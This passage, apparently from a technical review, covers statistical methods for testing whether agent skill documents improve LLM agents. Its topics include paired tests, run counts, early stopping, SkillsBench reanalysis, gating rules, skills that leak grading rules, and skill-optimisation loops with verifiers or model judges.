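Someone who reads a skill, or a transcript of an agent using one, can easily overrate the skill. Comparing the agent's results with and without the skill is safer, but with only three runs per condition, a useless skill often looks helpful or harmful by luck. Even a real gain may come from a quirk of the test.

### The paired test

In a paired test, only the skill should differ between the two conditions. The tasks, model version, harness, tools and limits on time and steps stay the same. Every run starts in a fresh copy of the environment, and the agent attempts each task several times in each condition. Using the same tasks matters because an uneven split of hard and easy tasks could easily outweigh the skill's effect.

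The two conditions should also run at about the same time. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) simulated a registry that tests skills before listing them. In one simulation, the registry compared new runs with stored results from before the provider improved its model. The skill had no effect, but the registry approved it at least 65% of the time under every statistical rule they tried.

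A skill can also change how many tokens an agent uses. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes two questions that need different tests. Someone deciding whether to install a skill can let the agent use as many tokens as it needs both with and without the skill, since the extra work is part of what the skill does. Someone with a fixed token limit needs to know whether the agent could do as well without the skill, using the same number of tokens. Zhang cites web-agent experiments by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which the gains from added guidance often disappeared once the plain agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed view of each page.

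The comparison has to include runs in which the agent never opened the skill. Suppose a skill has no effect and the agent passes half its runs with or without it, but happens to open the skill only in runs that it goes on to pass. Counting only those runs would give a pass rate of 100% with the skill and 50% without it. Zhang uses an example like this to show that pairing by task doesn't remove the bias, because the selection happens within each task.

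### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p, with or without the skill. One run then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of k runs has variance p(1 − p)/k. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance if the runs are independent. Its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to luck alone, is therefore

SE = √(2p(1 − p) / k)

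If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task and attempts it three times with a skill and three times without, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points from chance alone. Zhang calculates that a useless skill would then appear to lower the pass rate on 34% of tasks. Testing more tasks would measure that share more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

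Averaging over SkillsBench's 18 model-harness configurations divides the standard error for one task by √18, to about 10 points. A one-sided 5% test counts a loss as significant if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For the test to detect a true loss 80% of the time (80% power), the loss must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, put the smallest loss the test can reliably detect at roughly 24 points. The largest average loss on any SkillsBench task was 7.4 points, far too small to confirm. Ten trials per condition would lower the limit to about 13 points.

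The same reasoning gives the number of runs per condition, n, needed to detect a true gain Δ:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / Δ²

When p = 0.5, n is about 1,240 for a gain of 5 points (Δ = 0.05), 310 for 10 points and 80 for 20 points. With 30 runs per condition, as in the invoice example, a test can reliably detect only gains of about 32 points or more.

Fewer runs may be enough if tasks vary in difficulty, because results on very easy and very hard tasks vary less from run to run. If half the tasks have a pass rate of 90% and half have 10%, the average is still 50%, but detecting a 5-point gain takes only about 450 runs per condition. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that 137 pairs of runs can detect a 10-point gain, based on a simulation in which tasks vary in difficulty and the two runs in each pair share some random variation.

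These calculations apply only to the tasks tested, and more runs of those tasks can't show whether a skill helps on others. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of which skills a model can do without, estimates that attempting three tasks once each gives the wrong verdict for 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for attempting one task three times. Even nine attempts at that one task lower the estimated error only to 15.2%.

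Comparing two methods of writing skills takes further repetition, because the same method may produce a better or worse skill each time. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) found a median reported margin of 3.4 points across nine papers on methods that improve agents automatically. Reliably detecting a margin that size would require running each method from scratch 5 times on SpreadsheetBench and 19 times on ALFWorld. Detecting a 1.2-point margin would require 33 and 152 runs, respectively. For comparison, SkillLens's validated criteria raised accuracy by about 1.6 points on average.

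### Stopping early and trying again

Checking results as they arrive and stopping at the first significant one makes false positives much more common. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, a standard test with a nominal 5% error rate approved up to 34.5% of useless skills when they repeated it after every new task. The simplest solution is to choose the number of runs in advance.

Another solution is a test that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. Chettupalli and Dingari use one that works like a series of bets. In a simple version, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.25 after each win (only the run with the skill passes) and by 0.75 after each loss (only the run without it passes). Ties leave the stake unchanged. If the skill has no effect, wins and losses are equally likely, so the stake doesn't grow on average and has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever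 reaching 20. The tester can therefore approve the skill as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes at least 14 wins.

Even a valid test will eventually approve a useless skill if someone submits it often enough. A developer runs this risk by asking a model for 20 versions of a skill and keeping the first one that passes. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, 42.4% of useless skills passed at least once in 20 attempts. Making the test stricter with each new version reduced the rate to 2.4%.

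Stopping a test when the results look good also exaggerates the gain. When the true gain was 5 points, the estimate at approval was 67% too high on average.

### Apparent losses on SkillsBench

In November 2026, Zhang and Long reanalysed 8,769 public SkillsBench trials, which cover 28 configurations and 83 of the 87 tasks. They grouped the trials into 1,531 cells, one for each available configuration-task pair, and each cell had at most three trials per condition. Scores were higher with the skill in 598 cells, the same in 727 and lower in 206.

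For each task, they shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" among the trials in each cell and recalculated the average effect, repeating this 100,000 times. If a skill does nothing, the labels are arbitrary, so the actual average should be similar to the shuffled averages. After a correction for testing 83 tasks at once, 30 tasks had a significant gain and none had a significant loss. None of the 13 tasks with a negative average came close to significance, and the lowest *p* among them was 0.14 before the correction. Eight of these 13 tasks appear in both data releases that Zhang and Long combined, and the effect changed sign between releases in four of those eight.

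The test could detect only large losses, so this result doesn't prove that the skills are harmless. And in 60% of the cells, the agent failed every trial without the skill, so the skill couldn't have lowered its accuracy.

Zhang and Long therefore looked for harm another way. They set aside one trial per condition in each cell, used the remaining trials to find cells where the skill appeared to do harm, then checked those cells on the held-out trials. Averaged over 2,000 random splits, the apparent loss was 55.6 points on the trials used to choose the cells, but only 6.9 points on the held-out trials (95% interval 0.7 to 12.9).

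The difference is an example of *regression to the mean*. Extreme results in a cell are usually due partly to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next trial. The remaining 6.9 points suggest that some of the losses are real, but three trials are too few to show which ones. Technical faults that affected several trials in the same condition might also explain part of the remaining loss.

The same thing happened in cells where the agent scored at least 80% without the skill. The skill appeared to lower scores by 20.8 points in the trials used to select these cells, but the difference was 0.1 points in the held-out trials, with an interval of almost five points either way. So when a skill seems to hurt an agent that is already good at a task, the agent's baseline score may often just have been high by luck.

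### Loading a skill only when it seems needed

If skills appear to do harm mainly where the agent already succeeds, one response is to load them only elsewhere. Zhang and Long tested five such rules, known as gates. One skips the skill if the agent scored at least 0.8 without it. Three use random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, to predict whether the skill will help or hurt. The last picks whichever condition scored higher in each cell.

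They first evaluated each gate by replay, which uses the recorded score with the skill if the gate loads it and the recorded score without it otherwise. They then repeated the replay with shuffled labels, where no gate can have a real benefit. Finally, they tested the gates on held-out trials. The table gives the gain in points over always loading the skill.

| Gate | Replay | Shuffled labels | Held-out trials |
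|---|---|---|---|
| Skip if the score without the skill is at least 0.8 | +2.7 | +3.5 | 0.0 |
| Forest that maximises the predicted gain | +2.8 | +6.1 | −0.1 |
| Forest that avoids predicted losses | +1.7 | +5.5 | −0.9 |
| Forest that uses only the baseline score and harness | +0.7 | +5.3 | −1.4 |
| Pick the condition that scored higher | +5.5 | +9.5 | −1.7 |

The first three gates gained 1.7 to 2.8 points in replay, but they gained even more with shuffled labels, so replay shows gains even when there is no real effect. On held-out trials, none of the gates had a significant gain, and the last two had significant losses.

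Replay misleads because it uses the same trials to decide whether to skip the skill and to score the result. Suppose an agent has a true pass rate of 0.7 with or without the skill. It will pass all three trials without the skill 34% of the time (0.7³). The cutoff gate then skips the skill and records a score of 1.0, although the agent would pass only 70% of new trials. This adds 0.34 × 0.3, or about 10 points, to the cell's average score, even though neither the skill nor the gate changes the agent's true pass rate.

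A developer could avoid the problem by using one set of runs to decide when to load the skill and a new set to test that decision. Zhang and Long's results don't rule out a useful gate, because in the held-out test their gate was based on only one or two noisy trials per condition.

They also tested whether a skill's static features, such as its size, its mix of file types and the words it shares with the task, help predict losses. The forest with all 17 features had an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.50 is chance. But checking only whether the agent ever scored above zero without the skill gave 0.85, because a skill can't lower a score that is already zero.

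Among cells where a loss was possible, the forest's AUROC was 0.62. This fell to 0.55 when Zhang and Long held out whole tasks, so that the training data included no configuration's results on the test tasks. Every cell for a task has the same skill files, and the forest had apparently been using them to identify the task. A predictor can therefore look good in a test that shares tasks with its training data. The result doesn't show that harm can't be predicted from a skill's text, because the forest's features are crude and many of the losses were due to chance.

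### Gains that come from the test

Even a gain that recurs in new runs may not mean that the skill helps agents do the work better. Zhang and Long found three SkillsBench tasks where the skill contained a grading rule or definition that the prompt omitted.

One task is to calculate an earthquake's distance from a plate boundary to within 0.01 km. Three reasonable methods identify the same earthquake but give distances of about 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km. Only the second passes, and it requires a map projection that appears in the skill but not in the prompt.

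Another task is to analyse protein data using Excel formulas, but the grader reads only the results stored in the file. Zhang and Long submitted two workbooks with identical formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests, and the one without them passed three. The skill includes an instruction to recalculate the workbook before saving.

The third is the flood-risk task described earlier. The prompt doesn't define a flood, but the skill supplies the official threshold and the rule for counting flood days, so the large gain on this task may come partly from supplying a missing definition and not only from expert knowledge of statistics. For this task, the evidence comes from reading the code, not from testing the grader.

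These three tasks make up 4% of the cells but 17% of the summed gain. Without them, the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. Removing them probably overcorrects, because their skills contain other useful guidance. Adding the rules to the prompt in both conditions would separate the effect of the rules from that of the other guidance. Zhang and Long have published revised prompts for this purpose but haven't run agents with them. Their audit wasn't exhaustive, so other tasks may have the same problem.

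Knowing how a file will be read can be useful, for instance if another program will process it. But a person who opens the protein workbook in Excel would see the results either way. The SkillLens advice to write values instead of formulas raises a similar question.

Leaked answers can make a skill look more effective than it is. Li and colleagues automatically rejected SkillsBench skills that contained task-specific file names, expected outputs or commands copied from the reference solution. Skills revised with feedback from a verifier need particular care, because the feedback may contain parts of the answer. *SkillRevise* reports manually checking a sample of revised skills for answers and hidden grading facts.

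Testing a skill on new tasks offers better protection than inspecting it. Chettupalli and Dingari used a program to generate new versions of a task after the skill was final. To test this method, they planted the answers to 300 public examples in one skill. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent passed 12 of 191 new versions with this skill and 12 without it. The method can still fail if the skill includes a copy of the generator or a general solver for the tasks.

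The condition without a task's skill may still include other skills. Zhang and Long found that OpenHands often loads 48 built-in skills. These appeared in 155 of 184 audited trials with a task's skill and in four of the six audited trials without one. When they loaded alongside a task's skill, that skill was listed among many others. This might help explain why expert skills raised scores less in OpenHands than in the model makers' own harnesses, but the harnesses also differ in other ways.

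### Controls for the text itself

A paired test shows whether adding a document helps, but not whether the document's content is the reason. One control is an irrelevant document of the same length, like the office-supplies text in the data-science study. *SkillCenter* (2026) used three irrelevant skills as this control and compared them with three skills retrieved by keyword from a large library. The retrieved skills never did better than the irrelevant ones. In a separate test, the one skill an agent needed helped decisively, but only if the agent didn't already know what it contained.

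A skill's measured effect depends on the control text it is compared with. Chettupalli and Dingari tested a published skill for the Associated Press's news style against a control of similar length that gave general advice on journalism. The control contained none of the graded style rules, but it raised the number of passes by Claude Haiku 5.5 from 1 to 9 out of 44. The general advice may have reminded the model of conventions it already knew. Using only an unrelated text as the control would not have revealed this effect, so it helps to include both an unrelated control and one on the same subject.

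One experiment used a deliberately harmful mathematics skill containing false shortcuts. Across 600 questions, the open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 5.7 points higher in accuracy with the skill than without it, though the gain was too uncertain for the skill to pass the approval test. The model ran out of tokens in 35% of its answers without the skill and in 1% with it. The skill's advice to avoid long calculations may therefore have helped, even though its shortcuts were wrong.

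#### Random rules for coding agents

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of rule files, which a coding agent reads at the start of every session. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 ran once per condition on 58 software repairs that it had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts. It solved 50.0% of them without rules and 63.8% with rules written by experts, the same as with files picked at random from GitHub. With five other kinds of rules, including some for the wrong field and some in scrambled order, it solved between 56.9% and 60.3%.

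Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between conditions, even between any kind of rules and no rules, yet they conclude that having rules matters much more than what the rules contain. When they ran the no-rules condition three times in another experiment on the same tasks, it averaged 60.3%. Against that baseline, the seven kinds of rules would range from 3.4 points worse to 3.5 points better, so much of the apparent gain may come from one baseline score that was low by chance.

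All seven conditions beat the baseline, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. But all seven were compared with the same baseline run, so a low score on that run would make every kind of rule look good. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that random rules help. It also can't show that expert rules are no better than random ones, since it could detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

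Zhang and colleagues removed each of 18 expert rules in turn and tested the agent on 35 tasks. All three rules that seemed to help were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and all four that seemed to hurt were positive instructions. This fits SkillLens's criterion of banning harmful actions, but a difference of only two tasks was enough for a rule to count as helpful or harmful, and the pattern is no longer significant with a stricter threshold. In another test, the ban on new dependencies, which had seemed to help, was among the rules that most often broke tasks the agent had already solved.

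Other controls keep a skill's advice the same but change how it is presented. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares four rewritten versions of a skill with the original and with no skill. The rewrites range from general principles to concrete checklists, and all start from the same list of contents. Differences in length, wording and emphasis remain, so even a careful rewrite changes more than how general or concrete the advice is.

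### When to retire a skill

A model may stop needing a skill, which then only takes up context. Some published rules retire a skill when its effect is close to zero. Wang and colleagues object that the effect is also close to zero when the agent fails both with and without the skill. In that case the skill needs repair, or another model may still benefit from it.

One study generated a task for each of 1,251 public skills and used a language model to score an agent's work with and without the skill. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, 82 skills had perfect scores in both conditions and 18 had zero in both, so the effect was zero for all 100. A rule that retires skills with an effect of less than 10 points in either direction removed 57.5% of the skills for which the agent did badly in both conditions.

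Wang and colleagues instead retire a skill only if the model scores at least 0.8 without it. They also require that another model do better with the skill on the same task, because otherwise the task may be too easy to show whether the skill helps. Nearly half of the tasks where the model scored that high without the skill failed this check.

The new rule can't retire a skill for a task that the model fails, so part of its advantage on the original tasks comes from its design. A fairer test used one task to make the decision and another to check it. The rule based on small effects retired 45% of the skills that agents couldn't use successfully on the other task, compared with 14% for the new rule. This comparison includes only 29 decisions.

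Wang and colleagues also deleted the retired skills from SkillsBench and reran the tasks. Deleting every skill lowered the average score by 19.1 points, but deleting the 18 skills their rule retired caused no detectable loss (a change of +0.2 points, interval −2.4 to +2.7). A rule based on small effects removed 31 skills, also without a detectable loss, so the benchmark doesn't show that the new rule keeps agents more accurate than that one.

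A high score without the skill can also be luck, as in the SkillsBench reanalysis, so Wang and colleagues recommend testing more tasks when that score is near 0.8. The decision has to be made separately for each model, because it changed for 14% to 23% of skills between any two of the four models they tested.

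## Methods that write skills and test them against outcomes

A system can test a skill while a model is still writing it and keep only the changes that raise the score. On SkillsBench, skills revised with some form of testing have scored 4 to 18 points above expert skills. The two largest gains come from systems that revised each skill on the same task later used to score it. When researchers instead started from a sound skill and scored the result on new tasks, the average gain was close to zero.

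### The common loop

Most of these methods divide the tasks into three sets, as *GraphSkillEvo* (2026) describes. Runs on the training tasks give the model something to learn from, the validation tasks decide which version to keep, and the test tasks stay unused until the end. In outline:

```
best = starting skill
best_score = score of best on the validation tasks

repeat until the budget runs out:
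    run the agent with best on some training tasks
    candidate = a model's edit of best, based on those runs
    new_score = score of candidate on the validation tasks
    if new_score > best_score:
        best = candidate
        best_score = new_score

score best, the starting skill and no skill on the test tasks, once
```

The *optimiser* is the system that proposes the edits, and the *gate* is the rule that accepts or rejects them. For the invoice skill, the optimiser might propose writing numbers instead of formulas, and the gate would keep this edit if the agent then passed more validation tasks. *SkillOpt* (2026), which several later studies use or test, follows this pattern and changes the document but not the model.

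The quality of the score limits how well the loop can work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Grader?* that self-improving agents usually depend on an existing reliable metric, which many real applications lack. The methods below differ mainly in where they get the score.

### Scores from task verifiers

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, use verifiers throughout. Their optimiser is an agent, and each round has six steps:

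1. The optimiser reads the record of earlier versions and their scores.
2. It runs the current skill on training tasks and works out why attempts failed.
3. It writes one or two new versions, each with a predicted effect and a result that would disprove the prediction.
4. It scores the new versions on validation tasks.
5. A separate reviewer, which can't see the optimiser's reasoning, rejects versions that change nothing of substance, that agents never open or that are unusable.
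6. The optimiser chooses a version to continue from, or stops. It can write at most four versions of each skill.

In one task, an agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene. All 60 individual parts passed, but a merged file failed because the agent had ignored how parts move with their group. After the optimiser added a script and two rules about groups and coordinates, the skill passed all five test runs, up from none.

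The six steps form a meta-skill, which the optimiser can revise in the same way. A meta-skill's score is the average improvement in the skills it helps produce.

With GPT-6 Luna in Codex, agents passed 45.5% of runs on 83 SkillsBench tasks without a skill, 42.9% with self-generated skills, 56.4% with expert skills and 60.7% with Skill∞. When the Skill∞ loop used the original meta-skill, they passed 55.9%, about the same as with expert skills, so the lead over expert skills came from revising the meta-skill.

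That lead amounts to about 18 of 415 runs, and it depends heavily on five mathematics tasks, where Skill∞ scored 92% and expert skills 40%. On the other 78 tasks, the lead is just over one percentage point. Expert skills scored 10 to 17 points higher in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. A run counted as a pass if it earned any credit, so these pass rates aren't comparable with those from studies that require full marks.

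The optimiser had more information than the writer of an ordinary self-generated skill. The original meta-skill tells it to read the training tasks' tests and gives it access to their reference solutions. In the 3D example, the rule about groups came from the reference solution. The gap between 42.9% and 60.7% therefore reflects the value of worked answers to similar tasks as well as testing. This access also makes it easier for a skill to pick up patterns specific to the grader.

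The gate is also looser than the one in the outline, because the optimiser may select a version that only ties with its parent. With the original meta-skill, the optimiser selected 83% of tied versions. With the revised one, which calls for evidence that the agent made progress on the targeted failure, it selected 54%. Accepting ties lets the optimiser build on partial progress but lets untested advice accumulate.

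Optimising one skill used about 8.7 million input tokens, most of them cached. Revising the meta-skill cost about as much as eleven such optimisations, but is only needed once. Tao and colleagues also found that larger budgets raised scores, but they tested this on tasks where the default budget had already helped a lot.

### Tests that the system writes itself

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one model session to write a skill and another to write tests for it, because a pass or fail result alone gives an optimiser little help in finding a mistake. The tester receives the task, its input files and the agent's output, but not the skill or the writer's reasoning. If a test fails, the tester returns a diagnosis and suggested changes.

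Once the output passes all of these tests, the benchmark's verifier scores a fresh run. The writer receives only a pass or fail result. If the run failed, the tester writes stricter tests and the cycle repeats, with at most five checks by the benchmark's verifier. The system returns the version that scored best on those checks, so it still needs outcome labels.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the system's skills gave an average pass rate of 71.1% on 85 SkillsBench tasks, compared with 53.5% for expert skills and 30.6% for no skills. Without the tester, the system reached 41.1%, even though the real verifier still reported passes and failures. Agents that read only the background documents supplied to the skill writer reached 42.4%. Both of these comparisons come from single runs, but they suggest that detailed diagnosis helped much more than pass-or-fail results alone.

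One task is to find the orbital period of a planet to five decimal places. The self-written tests allowed an error of 1%, so an early version of the skill passed all 15 of them but failed one of the four real tests. Later, the tester marked a more accurate answer as wrong because it differed by 0.00002 days from the tester's own cruder estimate. Failures on the real tests eventually led the writer to switch to a better search method, and the final skill passed all five new runs.

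Those five runs, like the rest of the evaluation, tested a skill on the same task the system had used to develop it. The 71.1% therefore measures how reliably an agent can repeat a solution after long practice, not how well the skill works on other tasks. The expert skills were not refined using the verifier's verdicts.

The skills transferred to other models. Six models gained 35 to 44 points from skills developed with Opus. GPT-5.2 scored 65.0% with the Opus skills and 69.8% with skills developed using GPT-5.2 itself. This is good evidence that the skills weren't tied to one model, but little evidence that they would help with new tasks, because a worked solution to a particular task would also help many models.

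### Revision without outcome labels

Some methods work without a verifier. *SkillOptimizer* splits a skill into smaller subskills and maps the dependencies between them. It then generates practice prompts that cover the map and uses them to improve each subskill in repeated cycles. It raised pass rates for three families of agents in a test with 192 skills and 83 tasks.

Practice prompts of this kind can reveal that a skill's instructions omit a workflow mentioned in its description, but they are less likely to reveal errors in the model's own knowledge.

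*Self-Supervised Skill Optimization* (2026) also uses tasks without answers. It runs the current skill and several variants on the same batch, and has a model describe how the agent's behaviour differs. *SelfEvoSkill* compares runs with the skill to runs without it. If the agent makes the same mistake in both, the skill probably isn't the cause. If the mistake appears only with the skill, the system looks for the passage that caused it.

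SelfEvoSkill first turns the task's explicit requirements, such as file names and column headings, into fixed checks. Model-based evaluators then compare the two runs and mark passages to change or protect. Depending on the first comparison, the system either makes small corrections or replaces parts of the workflow. It undoes an edit if the next run breaks a requirement or the evaluators judge that the skill did harm. The system runs at most five rounds.

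This gives the model much more information than the repeated rewriting described earlier, which damaged expert skills. The model sees the task and the agent's behaviour, and it edits marked passages instead of rewriting the whole document each time. In one case, a chart skill led the agent to break a rule about column labels that it had followed without the skill. After revision cut the skill from 188 lines to 50, the agent passed all 13 checks.

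The average score across 89 SkillsBench tasks was 73.9% with revised skills, 56.7% with the original expert skills and 40.9% without a skill. But each figure takes the better of two attempts at every task. If an agent passes half the time, the better of two independent attempts passes 75% of the time. With revised skills, each attempt used a separately revised document, and choosing the better one requires the benchmark's score, which a user without outcome labels wouldn't have.

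Like CoEvoSkills, the system revised each skill on the task later used to score it. The result supports revising a skill for a specific task, but it doesn't show that the revised skill would help with other tasks.

In an experiment with another model, GLM-5.2, revising the skill based on one run with it and one without led to a score of 64.0%, compared with 59.4% when both runs used the skill. In 14 of 25 failures that the researchers examined, the revised skill contained the right guidance but the agent didn't follow it properly.

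### A language model as the gate

Where no verifier exists, the gate could use a language model's scores of the agent's answers. This differs from having a model pick the better of two skill documents, because the judge sees what the agent produced. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied when such a gate provides any useful information.

Their model assumes that a judge without an answer key has to solve the question itself, and approves an answer if it matches its own. Suppose there are k possible answers and the judge solves the question with probability c. It then approves a correct answer with probability c. It approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if all wrong answers are equally likely. The chance that it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

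AUROC = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

On four-option questions, a judge that answers 70% correctly has an AUROC of 0.80. A judge that guesses gets 25% right and has an AUROC of 0.50, so its scores are useless. The judge must therefore do better than guessing, but that isn't enough, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the agent will approve wrong answers more often than the formula implies.

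Chen and colleagues recorded a Claude Sonnet judge's scores during ordinary SkillOpt runs, without letting them affect the gate. On research mathematics, Sonnet solved 26.7% of five-option questions, and its AUROC was 0.49. On factual questions, it solved 56.7%, and its AUROC was 0.74. The AUROCs compare answers to the same question, so recognising which questions are easy does not raise them.

The researchers then let judges control the gate. The table shows the final accuracy and how often each gate made the wrong decision.

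| Task | Gate | Final accuracy | Harmful changes accepted | Useful changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | verifier | 90.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Factual questions | better judge | 82.5% | 0% | 44% |
| Factual questions | weaker judge | 84.2% | 33% | 33% |
| Factual questions | random | 87.5% | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | verifier | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | weak judge | 23.8% | 50% | 50% |
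| Mathematics | random | 35.0% | 25% | 25% |

The better judge accepted no harmful changes but blocked many useful ones, and final accuracy was no higher than with random decisions. Each gate had only two or three repetitions, so the exact rates are unreliable. At most, the experiment supports using a competent judge as a cautious filter against harmful changes, and it gives no reason to expect a judge to find the best skill.

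A developer who wants to use a judge could first test it on tasks with known solutions. Unfinished answers should count as failures. On graduate science questions, Sonnet's accuracy was 84.0% when unfinished answers were left out and 62.6% when they counted as failures. On similar but less familiar questions, it was 54.7%. The developer should then check the judge's scores against real outcomes for the agent in question, since the formula covers only tasks with a single correct answer.

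Judging longer agent runs is also difficult. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), an agent with written judging instructions classified 50.8% of skill-assisted runs correctly, and 58.6% after three revisions of the instructions. *The Blind Curator* (2026) describes a related risk for systems that delete skills after repeated failures. If a biased judge misses the failures, the bad skills stay in the library.

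### How often testing accepts a change

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, recorded every version that such a loop tried. They tested 14 combinations of three models and five sets of tasks. For each combination they ran the loop three times, once showing the optimiser both successful and failed runs, once only failures, and once only successes. Each loop had up to ten rounds, with at most four edits per round.

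| What the optimiser saw | Versions tried | New validation bests | Final skills selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 132 | 23 (17.4%) | 9 |
| Failures only | 135 | 21 (15.6%) | 2 |
| Successes only | 121 | 11 (9.1%) | 0 |
| Total | 388 | 55 (14.2%) | 11 |

Only 55 of 388 versions beat the best earlier score. In three of the 14 combinations, no new version was selected, so the starting skill remained. Most of the 55 improvements came in the first four rounds, but six of the 11 selected skills came from rounds 6 to 9.

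Luck alone could produce many new best scores. If every version were equally good and scores never tied, the first edit would beat the starting skill half the time, the second would beat both earlier scores a third of the time, and so on. Over the rounds that Liu and colleagues ran, chance would then produce about 81 new best scores, more than the 55 they observed. Ties and harmful edits reduce the number expected by chance, so the comparison doesn't show that all the gains were luck. But a count of accepted edits can't show that a skill is improving.

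The validation scores were noisy. In one loop, an unchanged skill scored between 71.4% and 83.7% in eight validation runs on the same 49 questions. On the held-out test tasks, nine of the 11 selected skills beat the starting skill. The average gain was 17.6 points on validation and 12.6 on the test. All three spreadsheet skills gained at least 28 points on the test, and the other eight gained an average of about 4.6.

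Some test results are also too uncertain to interpret. On a set of mathematics questions, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 10.4% with the starting skill and 20.8% with the selected one, but it scored 23.6% when the test was repeated with the starting skill. With GPT-5.5, the selected skill appeared to lower the score by 6.6 points, to 42.5%, but three runs with the starting skill ranged from 40.6% to 49.1%.

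#### Why failures help here but not in SkillLens

All 11 selected skills came from loops that showed failures to the optimiser. Two of the three feedback options included failures, so if the kind of feedback made no difference, this would happen about once in 86 experiments. The spreadsheet tasks give stronger evidence. Skills from loops that showed failures raised the test score by 25 to 40 points, while skills from loops that showed only successes changed it by between −2.5 and +8.2 points.

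In GPT-5.5's failed runs, formulas were leaving required cells empty, so the optimiser added instructions to write values, reopen the file and check the cells. The same quirk of spreadsheet tests accounted for some of the gains in SkillLens, and it is hard to discover from successful runs because it doesn't appear in them. The gain was smaller, at 2.9 points, when GPT-5.5 had to edit whole sheets in new workbooks instead of individual cells.

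Yet in SkillLens, pools that contained only failures gave the worst skills on all three task sets tested. The two results are compatible because the experiments used the model differently. The SkillLens extractor had to write an entire skill from the pool, and failed runs alone might show what to avoid but not what works. Liu and colleagues' optimiser made a few corrections to an existing skill, using the difference between the output and the expected result where that was available. The gate then discarded corrections that lowered the score.

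Successful runs were still useful in both experiments. Nine of Liu and colleagues' 11 selected skills came from loops that included successful runs, and in SkillLens, pools made up mostly of successful runs worked best for software repair. The optimiser can learn from successes what to preserve, but without failures it may generalise from coincidences. Given eight successful mathematics runs, the DeepSeek optimiser proposed answering with the full text of an option instead of its letter. Validation accuracy fell from 40.0% to 11.4%, and the gate rejected the change.

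### Gains from selection and the cost of extra rules

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, measured how much of a reported gain comes from picking the skill version that scored best by chance. They tested three published optimisers, GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam, on terminal work, customer service and business workflows. All three started from a hand-written skill that tells the agent to make a fresh, complete check before it reports that a task is finished.

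The optimisers produced 16 new skills for two models. With these skills, the models' average success rate on new tasks was 0.1 points higher than with the hand-written skill. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the gate for each optimiser, using copies of the starting skill in place of new versions. The copies showed apparent validation gains about as large as those of the new versions.

Keeping the highest of several validation scores can produce an apparent gain even when the skills are identical. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 30 validation tasks. Its score then has a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the gate compares a starting skill with five identical copies and keeps the highest of the six scores, the average apparent gain is about 1.27 standard deviations, or 11 to 12 points. If the agent instead passes half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half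 10% of the time, the average apparent gain is about 7 points.

The size of the gain also depends on the starting skill. When two of the optimisers started with a three-word skill, GPT-6 Luna's success rate on business workflows rose by 18 and 19 points, but only to the level it reached when they started with the hand-written skill. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues saw much larger gains on spreadsheets, where the agents started with accuracies of 40% to 50%. A loop can quickly add a missing piece of advice, after which there can be little left to improve.

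The new skills used about 16% more input tokens than the original. Of 97 edits that went through validation, 91 made the skill longer, and about half of the added rules told the agent to check its work again. The text itself was a small part of the cost. Each turn sends the whole conversation back to the model, so the total input over R turns is

X = R × F + R(R − 1)/2 × h

Here F is the fixed text, including the skill, and h is what each turn adds to the conversation. With F at 5,000 tokens and h at 1,000, an agent uses 290,000 input tokens over 20 turns and 341,000 over 22, which is almost 18% more tokens for 10% more turns. Shortening the skill would save little unless the agent also took fewer turns.

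When Zhou and colleagues moved some of the skills to another model or benchmark, the benefits disappeared but most of the overhead remained. They recommend accepting an edit only if its gain exceeds what selection alone would produce, penalising edits for the turns they add, and letting the optimiser delete and merge rules.

Money spent on revising a skill could instead pay for more attempts at each task. Liu and colleagues compared the two with GPT-5.5. On trivia questions, the agent scored 77.5% with the starting skill when it had up to six attempts and any correct answer counted, and 77.9% with the revised skill in one attempt. On spreadsheets, it scored 54.8% with the starting skill in up to four attempts, and 85.8% with the revised skill in one. Extra attempts help when the agent sometimes finds the right approach unaided, but someone still has to identify the correct answer.

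### Refining skills for one task

A general skill may not need improving for every task if an agent can adapt it when a task arrives. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* tested this with skills that an agent finds in a large public collection. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, finding skills and refining them for the task raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. Refinement worked best when the search had found relevant, reasonably good skills.

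The combined result doesn't separate the effect of the search from the effect of refinement. The agent must also repeat the refinement for every task, whereas reusing an ordinary skill takes little extra computation. The refined document may suit only that task and model, so saving it to the library as a general skill would require a separate test.

### Checking one generated skill

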